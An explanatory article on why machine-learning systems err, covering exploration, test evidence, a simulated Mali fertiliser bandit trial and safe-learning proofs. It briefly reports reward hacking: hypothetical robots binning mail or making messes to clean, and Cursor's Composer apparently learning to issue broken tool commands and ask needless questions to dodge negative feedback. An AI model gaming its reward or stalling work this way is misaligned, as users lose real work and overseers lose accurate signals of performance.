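# Why AI systems make mistakes while learning, and how far those mistakes can be limited where stakes are high

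## How learning systems come to make mistakes

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets better at a task, such as recognising a diseased leaf or steering a car, by adjusting itself to data. A programmer writes a procedure that makes a guess, measures how far off it was, and changes the program slightly so that the next guess is closer. Nobody writes down the full rules for the task. Most AI systems now in use, from spam filters to chatbots, were built this way.

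Mistakes are therefore part of how such a system works. On stored data they waste only computing time. They do more harm when the guess is a fertiliser dose, a message to a patient or a turn across traffic. Some systems can get the data they need only by acting in such settings and recording what happens. Deployers (the firms, hospitals and public bodies that use AI systems) can limit the damage in several ways. How well these work depends on where the mistakes come from and how many people or crops each mistake affects.

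### Learning by correction

The smallest possible learner has one adjustable number, called a weight, while a large language model has billions. The small learner predicts a quantity y from a quantity x by the rule y = wx, where w is the weight, and it learns by changing w. Suppose its only example has x = 2 and y = 6, and w starts at 1. It predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error, (wx − y)², is 16.

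The slope of the squared error shows which way to move w. The slope is 2x(wx − y), here 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16, so the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent, the standard method, subtracts the slope times a step size from w. With a step size of 0.1, w rises from 1 to 2.6 and the prediction becomes 5.2. The slope is now −3.2, so the next step is smaller and takes w to 2.92 and the prediction to 5.84. Each step removes four fifths of the remaining gap between the prediction and y.

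An engineer who wants faster learning might try a step size of 0.3. The first step moves w to 5.8 and the prediction to 11.6, which misses by 5.6, compared with 4 before training. The next two steps move the prediction to −1.84 and then to almost 17. Each correction goes in the right direction but too far, so the error grows with every step. In this example, a step size of 0.125 would bring the prediction to 6 in one step, and any step size above 0.25 would make it diverge. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the general limit for bowl-shaped error curves like this one as 2 divided by the curvature. The curvature here is 8, so the limit is 0.25.

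Large networks often exceed that limit without training breaking down, as *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* also notes. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) trained a small language-model network whose sharpest curvatures were 5% to 14% above the limit while training continued. Engineers do see sudden jumps in error during training, called loss spikes, which Farid compares to a ball thrown out of a steep valley. So large networks do overshoot, but engineers can't use the simple formula to predict where overshooting will start.

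Fast learning has a drawback even when the step size is below the limit. Suppose w has reached 3, which fits the first record, and a clerk then wrongly enters the second as x = 2 and y = 4. With a step size of 0.125, the learner lowers w to 2 and loses everything it learned from the first record. With a step size a tenth as large, its prediction for x = 2 falls only from 6 to 5.8. The slower learner is less affected by one bad record, but it would also take much longer to adjust if the 4 were correct and the relationship between x and y had changed.

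### Four sources of mistakes

If the learner above stopped after one step, it would output 5.2 when the correct answer is 6. This error comes from incomplete training, and more steps on the same data correct it.

Exploration is harder to avoid, because many tasks, unlike the example, have no record that contains the right answer. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment finds out how the patient does on it, but never how the same patient would have done on another. Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from rewards received after acting. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Because a reward gives information only about the action taken, the learner has to divide its tries between exploitation (taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far) and exploration (trying another action to find out how good it is).

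A standard textbook experiment compares always exploiting with sometimes exploring on 2,000 random problems, each with ten actions whose rewards vary by chance, and allows 1,000 tries at each problem. A learner that always exploited found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never returned to that action. A learner that picked at random one time in ten usually found the best action, but it could choose that action on at most 91% of its tries, because nine in ten of its random picks were other actions. Researchers use the term "regret" for the reward lost relative to a stated reference, usually the best policy.

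In that experiment, a bad pick loses a few points. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives a physical example in which a robot learning to deliver coffee might try throwing it, or hitting someone, and receive the penalty only afterwards. Some such mistakes are irreparable, meaning that no later good performance can make up for them.

A third source of mistakes is too little data, or data that doesn't cover the inputs the system will meet. One record with x = 2 and y = 6 fits the rules y = 3x, y = x + 4 and y = 1.5x² equally well. At x = 10 these rules give 30, 14 and 150, and the one-number model will output 30 with no sign that the input is unfamiliar, meaning unlike those in its training data. Language models also often guess where their training data is sparse. *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, an Indian Express report on a paper by three AI researchers, describes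 the same weakness in systems built from internet data, which perform unpredictably in real situations far from that data. New records can reduce these mistakes, but more training on the old ones does not. Where only action can produce new records, a deployer who forbids all exploration leaves the mistakes uncorrected.

Learning systems also make mistakes when the reward measures the wrong thing. If the clerk in the example had typed 60 for 6, gradient descent would have brought the error to zero and the model would be wrong by a factor of ten. Rewards can also go wrong in less obvious ways. *Social Impact* describes a hypothetical delivery robot that is rewarded for having no undelivered mail and puts the mail in the garbage, and a cleaning robot that makes messes so that it can clean them up. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had this problem with its coding agent, Composer. The company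 turns users' reactions into rewards and retrains the model on them. According to daily.dev, which summarised the company's account, the model learned to issue broken commands to its tools, which spared it negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking needless questions. Users can't reject an edit that the model never makes. Further training makes this kind of mistake worse, because the model gets better at collecting the wrong reward.

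### Training, frozen models and learning in use

The prediction of 11.6 hurt nobody, because it concerned a stored record. Most mistakes during training are similarly harmless, whether the system learns from old records or in a simulator, a computer model of the real setting. Mistakes can do harm once the system's outputs reach people, and it then matters whether the system is still changing.

Most publicly released language models do not learn while in use and change only when their maker releases an update. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, list learning as humans do among the abilities current models still lack. A model that does not learn in use does not explore or drift, but it also does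 not improve, so a fault that one user encounters will keep affecting similar users until an update fixes it.

Developers have good reasons not to let a released model go on learning. One is that it may forget what it has already learned. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which language models received successive rounds of further training. Their knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension declined, and in one benchmark the effects of safety training weakened too. Some of the loss was shallow, and developers could prevent much of it by leaving the lower layers of the network unchanged. Another reason is that the model would lose its certification, because test reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats this loss, more than computing time, as the main drawback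 of further learning after release.

A system's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen. Hou and colleagues describe systems that keep notes, reusable skills and working rules in files outside the model, and rewrite those files after deployment. A deployer who wants a fixed product has to freeze the files as well.

Learning in use means changing a policy based on the results of actions taken on real people, crops or equipment. Every source of mistakes is then present at once, and the earliest users get the half-trained model. Cursor routinely trains this way. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions several times daily and trains on which suggestions users accept. Each cycle of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its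 acceptance rate was 28% higher. Cursor also ships a new version of Composer every five hours. Cursor argues for training on live users because a simulator can imitate the computer quite well but the person directing it much less well.

The gains are measurable, and the method suits autocomplete, because a bad suggestion only irritates a programmer for a moment and takes one keystroke to dismiss. Very little of this applies to a system that sets drug doses.

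### A simple account of harm

Rough arithmetic makes the difference between these products plain:

expected harm = error rate × cases exposed per day × loss per error × days until someone notices

An imaginary insurer lets a model settle small claims. The model handles 1,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs $50 on average. Two weeks pass before anyone notices and switches the model off. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50 × 14, or $14,000, and the insurer can reduce it by lowering any of these four factors.

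| What the insurer does | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 × 1,000 × $50 × 14 | $14,000 |
| Trains the model longer and halves its error rate | 0.01 × 1,000 × $50 × 14 | $7,000 |
| Gives the model only 5% of claims at first | 0.02 × 50 × $50 × 14 | $700 |
| Delays payments by a day, so that staff can reverse most errors | 0.02 × 1,000 × $10 × 14 | $2,800 |
| Checks a sample daily and finds the fault in two days | 0.02 × 1,000 × $50 × 2 | $2,000 |
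| All four | 0.01 × 50 × $10 × 2 | $10 |

Only one of these measures improves the model. The 5% release is an example of staged deployment, in which a deployer first releases a system for a small or easy part of its intended use, then expands its use if the evidence supports doing so. Software firms do this routinely. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of engineering guidance, gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of traffic, it raises the overall failure rate to 1%, and a rollback, or return to the earlier version, stops these failures.

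The table slightly overstates the benefit of staged deployment because it treats the four factors as independent. Suppose the insurer notices a fault only after 20 complaints. At full exposure the model makes 20 errors a day, so the insurer notices after one day and $1,000 of losses. At 5% exposure it makes one error a day, so the insurer notices after 20 days, and the losses are again $1,000. Google assumes that detection takes about as long at either level of exposure, and calls its model very simple, with clear flaws. The assumption is reasonable because engineers track errors separately for the old and new versions, so a fault that is barely visible in the overall figures is obvious in those for the new version.

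*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits the loss more finely, into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, and the severity of that harm. The split is true by definition, but each part needs evidence. People most often fool themselves about the safeguards. If one check misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%, multiplying the rates to conclude that 2% get past both is valid only if the checks fail independently. Without evidence of independence, the share could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and it will be near 10% if the checks are two reviewers who rely on the same faulty record.

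Expected harm is an average, so it also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million loss adds $10 to the expected harm of a decision, the same as a certain loss of $10, but any insurer would treat the two differently. Srivastava therefore calls for assessing severe but plausible scenarios separately, and holds that a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable.

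### What a clean test record proves

The error rate is the factor that deployers most often claim to know, usually because they ran some tests and found no errors. But if the insurer tries its model on 300 past claims and finds no errors, it would be a mistake to enter zero in the formula. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n passes 30 or so. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 claims with no errors, the bound is 1%, because any higher error rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. With 1% in the formula, the insurer's two weeks could still cost $7,000.

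The rule was used in medicine long before AI engineers adopted it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, calculates that a robot with no failures in 20 trials may still fail up to 13.9% of the time, and one with none in 50 trials up to 5.8%. Srivastava calculates that getting this bound below one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

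Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of chatbots, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. One well-known test set has 520 requests. A result with no harmful replies is strong evidence about common failures, because it is only 0.07 times as likely at a harm rate of one in 100 as at one in 200. It is nearly worthless as evidence about rare failures, because it is 0.77 times as likely at one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000. Kaur concludes that no test set of practical size is enough for the rarest and worst harms, and that developers need another kind of evidence for them.

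All of this assumes independent trials, but real test cases tend to come in related groups. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting pages of one bank statement, or invoices on one supplier's template, as separate trials. Suppose the insurer's 300 claims came from ten repair shops, each with its own form, and the model reads each form either always correctly or always wrongly. The 300 claims then amount to only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Robot tests have the same problem when they share a room, an operator or a single long session.

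A record can also be clean because nobody looked hard for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a claim of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. If the detection rate is known, the correction is simple. For example, if the insurer's checkers catch half of all errors, 300 clean claims put the upper bound on the error rate at 2%.

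Changing conditions do more damage, because a larger sample does not fix the problem. Three hundred trials on summer claims are little evidence of how a model will handle a winter of burst pipes. If the model itself changes, the old trials describe a system that no longer exists. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A major change to a critical component would void the evidence, but a small patch to a minor one would not. A model that learns in use changes through many small updates, but the scheme does not model how small patches build up. It leaves each organisation to set its own limit on them.

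Heavy use can make up for some of this. Cursor's autocomplete handles 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. That is enough to measure quite rare faults in a version before the next one replaces it, provided that the faults show up in what users accept or reject. A clinic that treats 20 patients a day needs 15 days without an error from one unchanged version to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1%, which is impossible if the system updates every night.

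## What exploration costs in a simulated fertiliser trial in Mali

A maize field in southern Mali gives one harvest a year, so a fertiliser trial there produces evidence slowly, and some participating farmers must try practices that turn out badly. In *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers*, Gautron, Baudry and colleagues (2022) used a computer simulation to test whether a learning algorithm could reduce these losses. They compared it with the usual design, in which every practice gets an equal share of the fields for a few years. The peer-reviewed version, *A new adaptive identification strategy of best crop management with farmers* (2024), also relies on simulation alone, without real farmers or fields.

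### Bandit problems and regret

Choosing a fertiliser practice each season is a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing which pays best. On each try, the gambler picks one machine and sees only what that machine pays, just as a farmer sees only the harvest from the practice used. In the basic version, each option has a fixed average reward, and choosing an option does not affect the later rewards from any option.

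Regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy, is here a sum over all fields:

regret = sum of (average yield of the best practice − average yield of the practice used)

Because the formula uses averages, bad luck does not add to regret. If a farmer uses the best practice in a drought year, the harvest is poor but the regret is zero. If a trial's results never improve the choice of practice, regret grows in proportion to the number of fields. In a good trial, regret grows more and more slowly, so the average regret per field shrinks towards zero.

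Suppose that two practices differ by 300 kg of maize per hectare, and that yields under each vary from field to field with a standard deviation of 900 kg. An agency advises the owners of 1,000 one-hectare fields. It tests each practice on m fields and then recommends the apparent winner for all the others, a plan known as explore-then-commit. If Δ is the difference between the practices and n the number of fields, the expected regret is

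mΔ + (n − 2m) × Δ × P(wrong choice)

The first term is the loss on the m test fields that get the worse practice. The second is the loss on the remaining fields if the agency chooses the worse practice. The difference between the two test averages has a standard deviation of 900 × √(2/m), so the chance of a wrong choice is the chance that a normally distributed error with that standard deviation favours the worse practice by more than 300 kg.

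| Test fields per practice | Loss during the test | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected loss afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 kg | 23% | 67,000 kg | 70,000 kg |
| 50 | 15,000 kg | 4.8% | 13,000 kg | 28,000 kg |
| 100 | 30,000 kg | 0.9% | 2,000 kg | 32,000 kg |
| 200 | 60,000 kg | 0.04% | under 100 kg | 60,000 kg |

The smallest test has the highest expected loss, even though only ten farmers get the worse practice during it, because nearly a quarter of the time it leads the agency to give 980 farmers the wrong advice. The largest test almost always identifies the better practice, but 200 farmers use the worse one during it. Expected loss is lowest, at 27,000 kg, when the test uses about 62 fields per practice.

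The agency could not have worked out that number in advance, because it depends on the difference the trial is meant to measure. If the practices differed by 600 kg, the best test would use about 26 fields for each practice, and if they differed by 100 kg, about 140. Bandit algorithms do not need the number of test fields to be set in advance. As results arrive, they gradually move fields from the practices that seem worse to those that seem better.

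### Why some regret is unavoidable

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on regret. It applies to any learner that does well on every problem of a given kind, where doing well means that regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of tries, even the tenth root. Such a learner has to go on trying the worse options now and then. If N(T) is the number of times it uses a particular worse option in T tries, then in the long run

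expected N(T) ≥ ln(T) / K

where K measures how easily results can distinguish this option from one that is as good as the best. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, give a general version of the bound. There K is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the option's real results and any results that would make it at least equal to the best option.

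For normally distributed yields, K is Δ²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. With a difference of 300 kg and a standard deviation of 900 kg, K is 1/18, so the worse practice needs at least about 18 × ln(T) fields. Each tenfold increase in the number of fields then adds about 41 fields with the worse practice and 12,400 kg of lost maize.

The reason is that a few bad harvests could be bad luck. Until the learner has seen enough of them, its evidence is also consistent with the practice being the better one. Dropping the practice early would save some maize in this world, where the practice is worse, but would lose 300 kg on every field from then on if the practice were better.

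The bound describes how the loss grows over a very large number of tries, and is not a minimum for 1,000 fields. Putting T = 1,000 into the formula gives about 37,000 kg, more than the 27,000 kg that explore-then-commit loses at its best size. Explore-then-commit does so well here only because someone chose 62 test fields knowing both the difference and the number of fields. On 10,000 fields, the same test would have an expected loss of about 113,000 kg, because its 3% chance of a wrong choice stays the same however many fields there are.

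### The simulated trial

The Mali trial has 500 simulated farmers and ten fertiliser practices. Eight of the practices apply up to 135 kg of nitrogen per hectare in two or three doses, and some of these give the later doses only if enough rain has fallen or the plants are short of nitrogen. Another applies the 70 kg recommended for the region, and the last applies 180 kg, which is probably too much. Each season between 250 and 350 farmers volunteer, follow the advice they get and report their harvests. The trial lasts 20 seasons, and Gautron and colleagues ran it 960 times with different random weather. They divided the farmers into seven groups by soil type, and the algorithm learned separately for each group.

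DSSAT, an established crop simulator, generated the harvests using artificial weather based on 47 years of records from a nearby research station. Nobody can calculate regret in a real trial, because nobody knows which practice is best. Gautron and colleagues used the simulator to find out, running 100,000 seasons of each practice on each soil, and did not give the algorithm these results.

The researchers scored each harvest by its "yield excess", which is the extra grain compared with an unfertilised field, minus 15 kg for every kilogram of nitrogen used. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa gain about that much grain per kilogram of nitrogen on average. A practice that adds 2,000 kg of grain with 70 kg of nitrogen scores 950, and one that adds the same amount with 120 kg scores 200.

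The aim was to score well in bad seasons. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) at 30% is the average of the worst 30% of outcomes, so for ten harvests it is the average of the lowest three. Suppose one practice yields 3,000 kg every year, while another yields 5,000 kg in half the years and 1,000 kg in the rest. Both average 3,000 kg, but the CVaR at 30% is 3,000 kg for the first and 1,000 kg for the second. A family that lives on its maize has good reason to prefer the first. At 100%, CVaR is the average of all outcomes. Regret in the Mali trial is the gap in CVaR between the best practice and the one used, added up over the seasons.

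The algorithm works as follows for each soil type:

1. It starts a list of results for every practice, and puts one invented result in each list: 4,000 kg/ha, the highest yield excess thought possible.
2. For each volunteer, it gives every result in a list a random weight, with the weights in each list adding up to one.
3. It calculates the CVaR of each weighted list and recommends the practice with the highest figure.
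4. After the harvest, it adds the new results to the lists and starts again from step 2.

The algorithm explores because the weights are random. A practice might have two real results, 500 and 900, plus the invented 4,000. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the worst 30% contains all the weight on the 500 and a third of the weight on the 900, so the score is 633. With weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, the worst 30% also includes some of the weight on the 4,000, and the score is 2,383. A practice with few results therefore sometimes scores high and gets another trial, even after a run of bad weather. Once a practice has hundreds of results, no single weight matters much and the score stays close to the true CVaR. Baudry and colleagues had proved that, in the long run, the one-farmer-at-a-time form of this algorithm has no more regret than the lower bound requires.

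### Results

Gautron and colleagues compared the algorithm with two explore-then-commit plans, which tested all ten practices equally for three or five years and then used the one that seemed best. The last row of the table below compares regret with the score for perfect advice over 20 seasons, which is about 15,800 kg/ha when each soil type is weighted by its share of the fields.

| | Bandit algorithm | Equal testing for 3 years | Equal testing for 5 years |
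|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of yield excess over the first 4 seasons | 318 kg/ha | 168 kg/ha | 74 kg/ha |
| Regret per farmer over 20 seasons | 2,400 kg/ha | 3,385 kg/ha | 3,701 kg/ha |
| Regret as a share of the perfect score | 15% | 21% | 23% |

These are kilograms of yield excess in bad seasons, so they don't translate directly into sacks of maize. The bandit's regret also varied less from run to run. The bandit still learned slowly, partly because it didn't use results from one soil type to learn about another. The rarest soil covers 4% of the fields, which leaves about 12 volunteers a season to try ten practices. On a common soil of low fertility, the best practice made up 50% of the bandit's recommendations over 20 years, compared with 31% under five years of equal testing.

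The bandit did no better than equal testing in two respects. On one clay loam it recommended the best practice 27% of the time, compared with 26% for five years of equal testing. The choice mattered little there because three of the practices were almost equally good. More importantly, the bandit lost its advantage when Gautron and colleagues scored the practices by their ordinary average instead of their worst 30%. Three years of equal testing then had the lowest regret, and the bandit only tied with five years. They suggest that three years happened to suit this problem. That is plausible, since five years did worse, but a trial planner could not have known it beforehand.

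The distribution of losses among farmers matters as well as the total, so after the 2022 version of the algorithm chooses the season's recommendations for a soil type, it gives the most promising ones to the farmers who have lost most so far. Gautron and colleagues report that almost no farmer then lost more than 7,500 kg/ha over 20 seasons, whereas some did under equal testing.

Neither version compares the bandit with a programme that runs no trial and gives everyone the region's recommended 70 kg. That practice was the best on five of the seven soils, which make up 66% of the fields. Such a programme would have had less regret than the bandit unless the recommended practice scored, on average, more than 350 kg/ha below the best practice on the other two soils. The comparison favours the recommendation, which itself came from crop-model simulations, and results on real fields may differ.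 But it shows that exploration is worthwhile only if current practice leaves enough room for improvement.

### From the simulation to real fields

The simulated farmers had an easier problem than real ones would. Every farmer got separate random weather, so 300 harvests counted as 300 independent results. In a real drought, most neighbouring farmers' crops fail together, so their harvests provide much less information. The simulator also left out pests, diseases and weeds, all the farmers followed the advice exactly, and the climate stayed the same for 20 years. Gautron and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications. For a changing climate, they suggest letting the algorithm discard old results, which would force it to keep testing.

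Real yields are probably also noisier. Gautron and colleagues cite 86 maize trials on farms near Koutiala, in which the middle half of yields ranged from 1,200 to 3,100 kg/ha. If the yields followed a normal distribution, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 1,400 kg/ha. In the simulation, yields under the best practices had standard deviations of 500 to 700 kg/ha. The number of fields needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a real trial might need at least four times as many fields.

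A search found no later field trials of the method. *Risk-Aware Bandits for Best Crop Management* (Baudry and Gautron, 2024) again used crop-model simulations. The closest work with real harvests is *Nonlinear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (Arya and Lin, 2025), which tested its algorithms by replaying records of past nitrogen trials on maize in the American Midwest. No farmer acted on the algorithms' advice. The algorithms assume that yield follows one of the standard curves from crop science, which rise with the nitrogen dose and then level off. A harvest at one dose therefore also gives information about other doses, and Arya and Lin found that the algorithms learned faster as a result.

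Researchers have run adaptive trials with real farmers on less risky questions. PAD's *Adaptive experiments for efficient and iterative inquiry* describes a trial in India of six ways to time and announce an automated telephone survey, where a bad choice leads to an unanswered call. The trial used a method from Kasy and Sautmann's *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (2021). Unlike a bandit algorithm, this method is designed to help researchers make the best choice after the trial, even if participants get worse results during it.

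### Staying close to a known baseline

In its first season the Mali algorithm assigns the ten practices at random, including the bad ones. Some deployers cannot afford such a start. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to find a better design for its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue. They require that after every round t

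total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

where μ₀ is the average reward of the current design, called the default, and α is the share that the company can risk, here 0.1.

The rule works like a savings account. Suppose the default is a fertiliser practice that yields 3,000 kg/ha, so that the required average is 2,700 kg. Every field with the default adds 300 kg to the savings, and a field with a new practice that yields 2,400 kg takes 300 kg out. The yield of an untried practice is unknown and might be zero, which would take out 2,700 kg, so the algorithm has to use the default on nine fields before it can run the first test.

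Wu and colleagues built this rule into a standard bandit algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound"). UCB calculates the highest average reward each option could plausibly have, given the results so far, and picks the option with the highest figure. It therefore favours options that have done well and options with few results. Before each choice, the conservative version also calculates the lowest plausible total reward if it takes the option UCB picked, and uses the default instead if that total would break the rule.

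This protection makes learning slower. With K alternatives and n rounds, ordinary UCB has a worst-case regret of order √(nKL), where L grows very slowly with n. The conservative version adds a term of order KL/(αμ₀). Lowering the permitted loss α from 10% to 5% doubles this extra term, but a longer trial barely increases it. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if it has to satisfy the rule only at the end.

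The extra term matters little for a website with millions of visitors but would matter a great deal in Mali. If nine fields have to use the default practice before each alternative is first tested, testing nine alternatives once takes 90 fields. On the rarest soil, with 12 volunteers a season, that would take more than seven seasons. The simulated bandit could try nearly all the practices on that soil in its first season or two.

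The rule protects the total, but individual farmers can still lose badly. If one farmer's crop fails in a test, good harvests on other fields can keep the total above 90% of the baseline without feeding that farmer's family. The savings account also assumes that later gains can make up for any loss, but some losses can't be made up. Other researchers have proposed stricter rules. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards actually received instead of their expected values. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward to reach a set share of the baseline in every round. A learner under that rule can't save up for a risky test and can try only what its evidence already shows to be nearly as good as the default, such as a slightly smaller dose of the same fertiliser.

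## What can be proved about learning without irreparable mistakes

Bandit algorithms depend on being able to try again after a mistake, as a farmer who loses one harvest to a bad fertiliser practice can plant again next year, but some actions rule this out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which a learner has two untried actions. One leads to a state that gives one point per step forever, and the other to a state that gives no points forever. The learner can't leave either state and has no evidence about which action leads to which.

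Over 1,000 steps, the wrong choice loses 999 points, so a learner that guesses has an expected regret of about 500. In a longer run the expected regret is still half a point per step. A cleverer algorithm can't do better, because it can learn which action is right only by taking one of them, and that choice can't be undone.

### How ordinary guarantees avoid the problem

Most proofs about regret make assumptions that rule out Heaven or Hell. Proofs about bandits usually assume a limit on how much the learner can lose in a single try. When actions affect later situations, proofs usually assume either that someone resets the learner from time to time, as a game restarts after a defeat, or that the learner can get from any state to any other. Under any of these assumptions, a learner can try everything and make up the loss later.

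Other proofs redefine regret to compare the learner with the best policy only in the states the learner reaches. A learner in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there gives zero reward and the best policy would do no better.

These assumptions suit a website or a board game, but not surgery. Training in a laboratory, where every error can be repaired, only partly solves the problem. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general system will still encounter new situations after its release.

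### What a learner needs in advance

To regain a guarantee, the learner needs some source of information other than its own trials. The simplest is a complete list of the actions that cause irreparable harm. The learner then doesn't have to discover which actions are dangerous by trying them, but few real settings have such a list.

Other proofs rely on a known safe fallback, such as the default option in the conservative bandits of Wu and colleagues. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) points out that such proofs generally need two further conditions: a limit on the harm from any one step, and a fallback that stays below the permitted harm by a known margin. Suppose the rules permit an expected 10 units of damage a day, the fallback causes 6, and an untried action could cause at most 400. The learner can try that action on a random 1% of days, because the expected damage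 is then at most 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 400 = 9.94 units a day. If the possible damage had no limit, trying the action even one day in a million could exceed the permitted 10 units.

The learner can also have a mentor, a person or system it can ask what to do. If the mentor knows which action leads to Heaven, one answer solves the problem. The hard part is deciding when to ask, since a learner that asks at every step has learned nothing it can use alone.

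### Why a few questions are not enough in general

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner whose only aim is to avoid an irreparable mistake, which the paper calls a catastrophe. At each step, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these chances, so small risks add up quickly. If each action is 99.99% safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps is only about 37%.

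The learner never observes these chances, because in practice people see only whether a disaster happened. It therefore needs some reason to apply the mentor's answer for one input to another input. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": using the mentor's action for input x′ at a different input x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

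where L is a fixed number. Advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

Even with this assumption, they prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks to zero, the worst-case gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner's approaches 100 percentage points. The proof divides the possible inputs, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle. The safe action varies without any pattern, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

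Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and on average guesses wrong in half of them, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. The average risk per wrong action is only one in 40,000, but the learner's chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000. A mentor who knows the safe action in each section would be certain to survive.

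With a million sections, local generalization would make each wrong action so mild that a learner could be wrong at every step and still survive more than 60% of the time. The proof therefore uses many more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than steps.

The learner can avoid this result if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. Suppose the mentor always takes one action below some cut-off and the other action above it. Each answer gives information about many other inputs, and after 1,000 questions at random inputs, the region where the cut-off might lie is only about 0.002 wide. Plaut and colleagues prove a general version for policies from a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign the two actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-off rules, whereas in the example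 with sections it grows with the number of sections. This version also requires the inputs to be random and not too concentrated. If an opponent may choose them, the proof needs a stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. It asks the mentor what to do on a small random share of steps, and also whenever the current input is far from every earlier input where the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. When the mentor answers, the algorithm lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. The weights limit how many wrong actions it takes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. As the number of steps grows, both the total extra risk and the share of steps with questions go to zero.

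### Earning rewards as well as avoiding disaster

Avoiding catastrophe is not enough for a useful system, because a delivery robot that never leaves its charger avoids most disasters. The 2025 proof by Plaut and colleagues also covers rewards. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven gets the full penalty. The proof builds the learner in stages:

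1. It starts with an ordinary learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. If the mentor's policy comes from a simple class, this learner makes very few mistakes, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.
2. It then lets the learner ask on only k of the T steps, chosen at random. With less to learn from, the learner makes at most about T/k times as many mistakes.
3. It adds the distance check. The learner also asks whenever the nearest earlier input with a matching answer is more than ε away, so each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk.
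4. It converts risk into reward. A learner with little extra risk mostly stays in the kind of states that the mentor would reach. Straying from them can cost at most one point per step, so the total regret is at most about T times the total extra risk.

For a million steps and inputs described by a single number, the proof sets k at about 31,600 and ε at 0.001. If we ignore constants and logarithms and take L as 1, the learner makes about 32 mistakes that each add 0.001 of risk, or 0.032 in total. Multiplying that by a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 points, or 0.03 per step. The learner asks on about 3% of steps.

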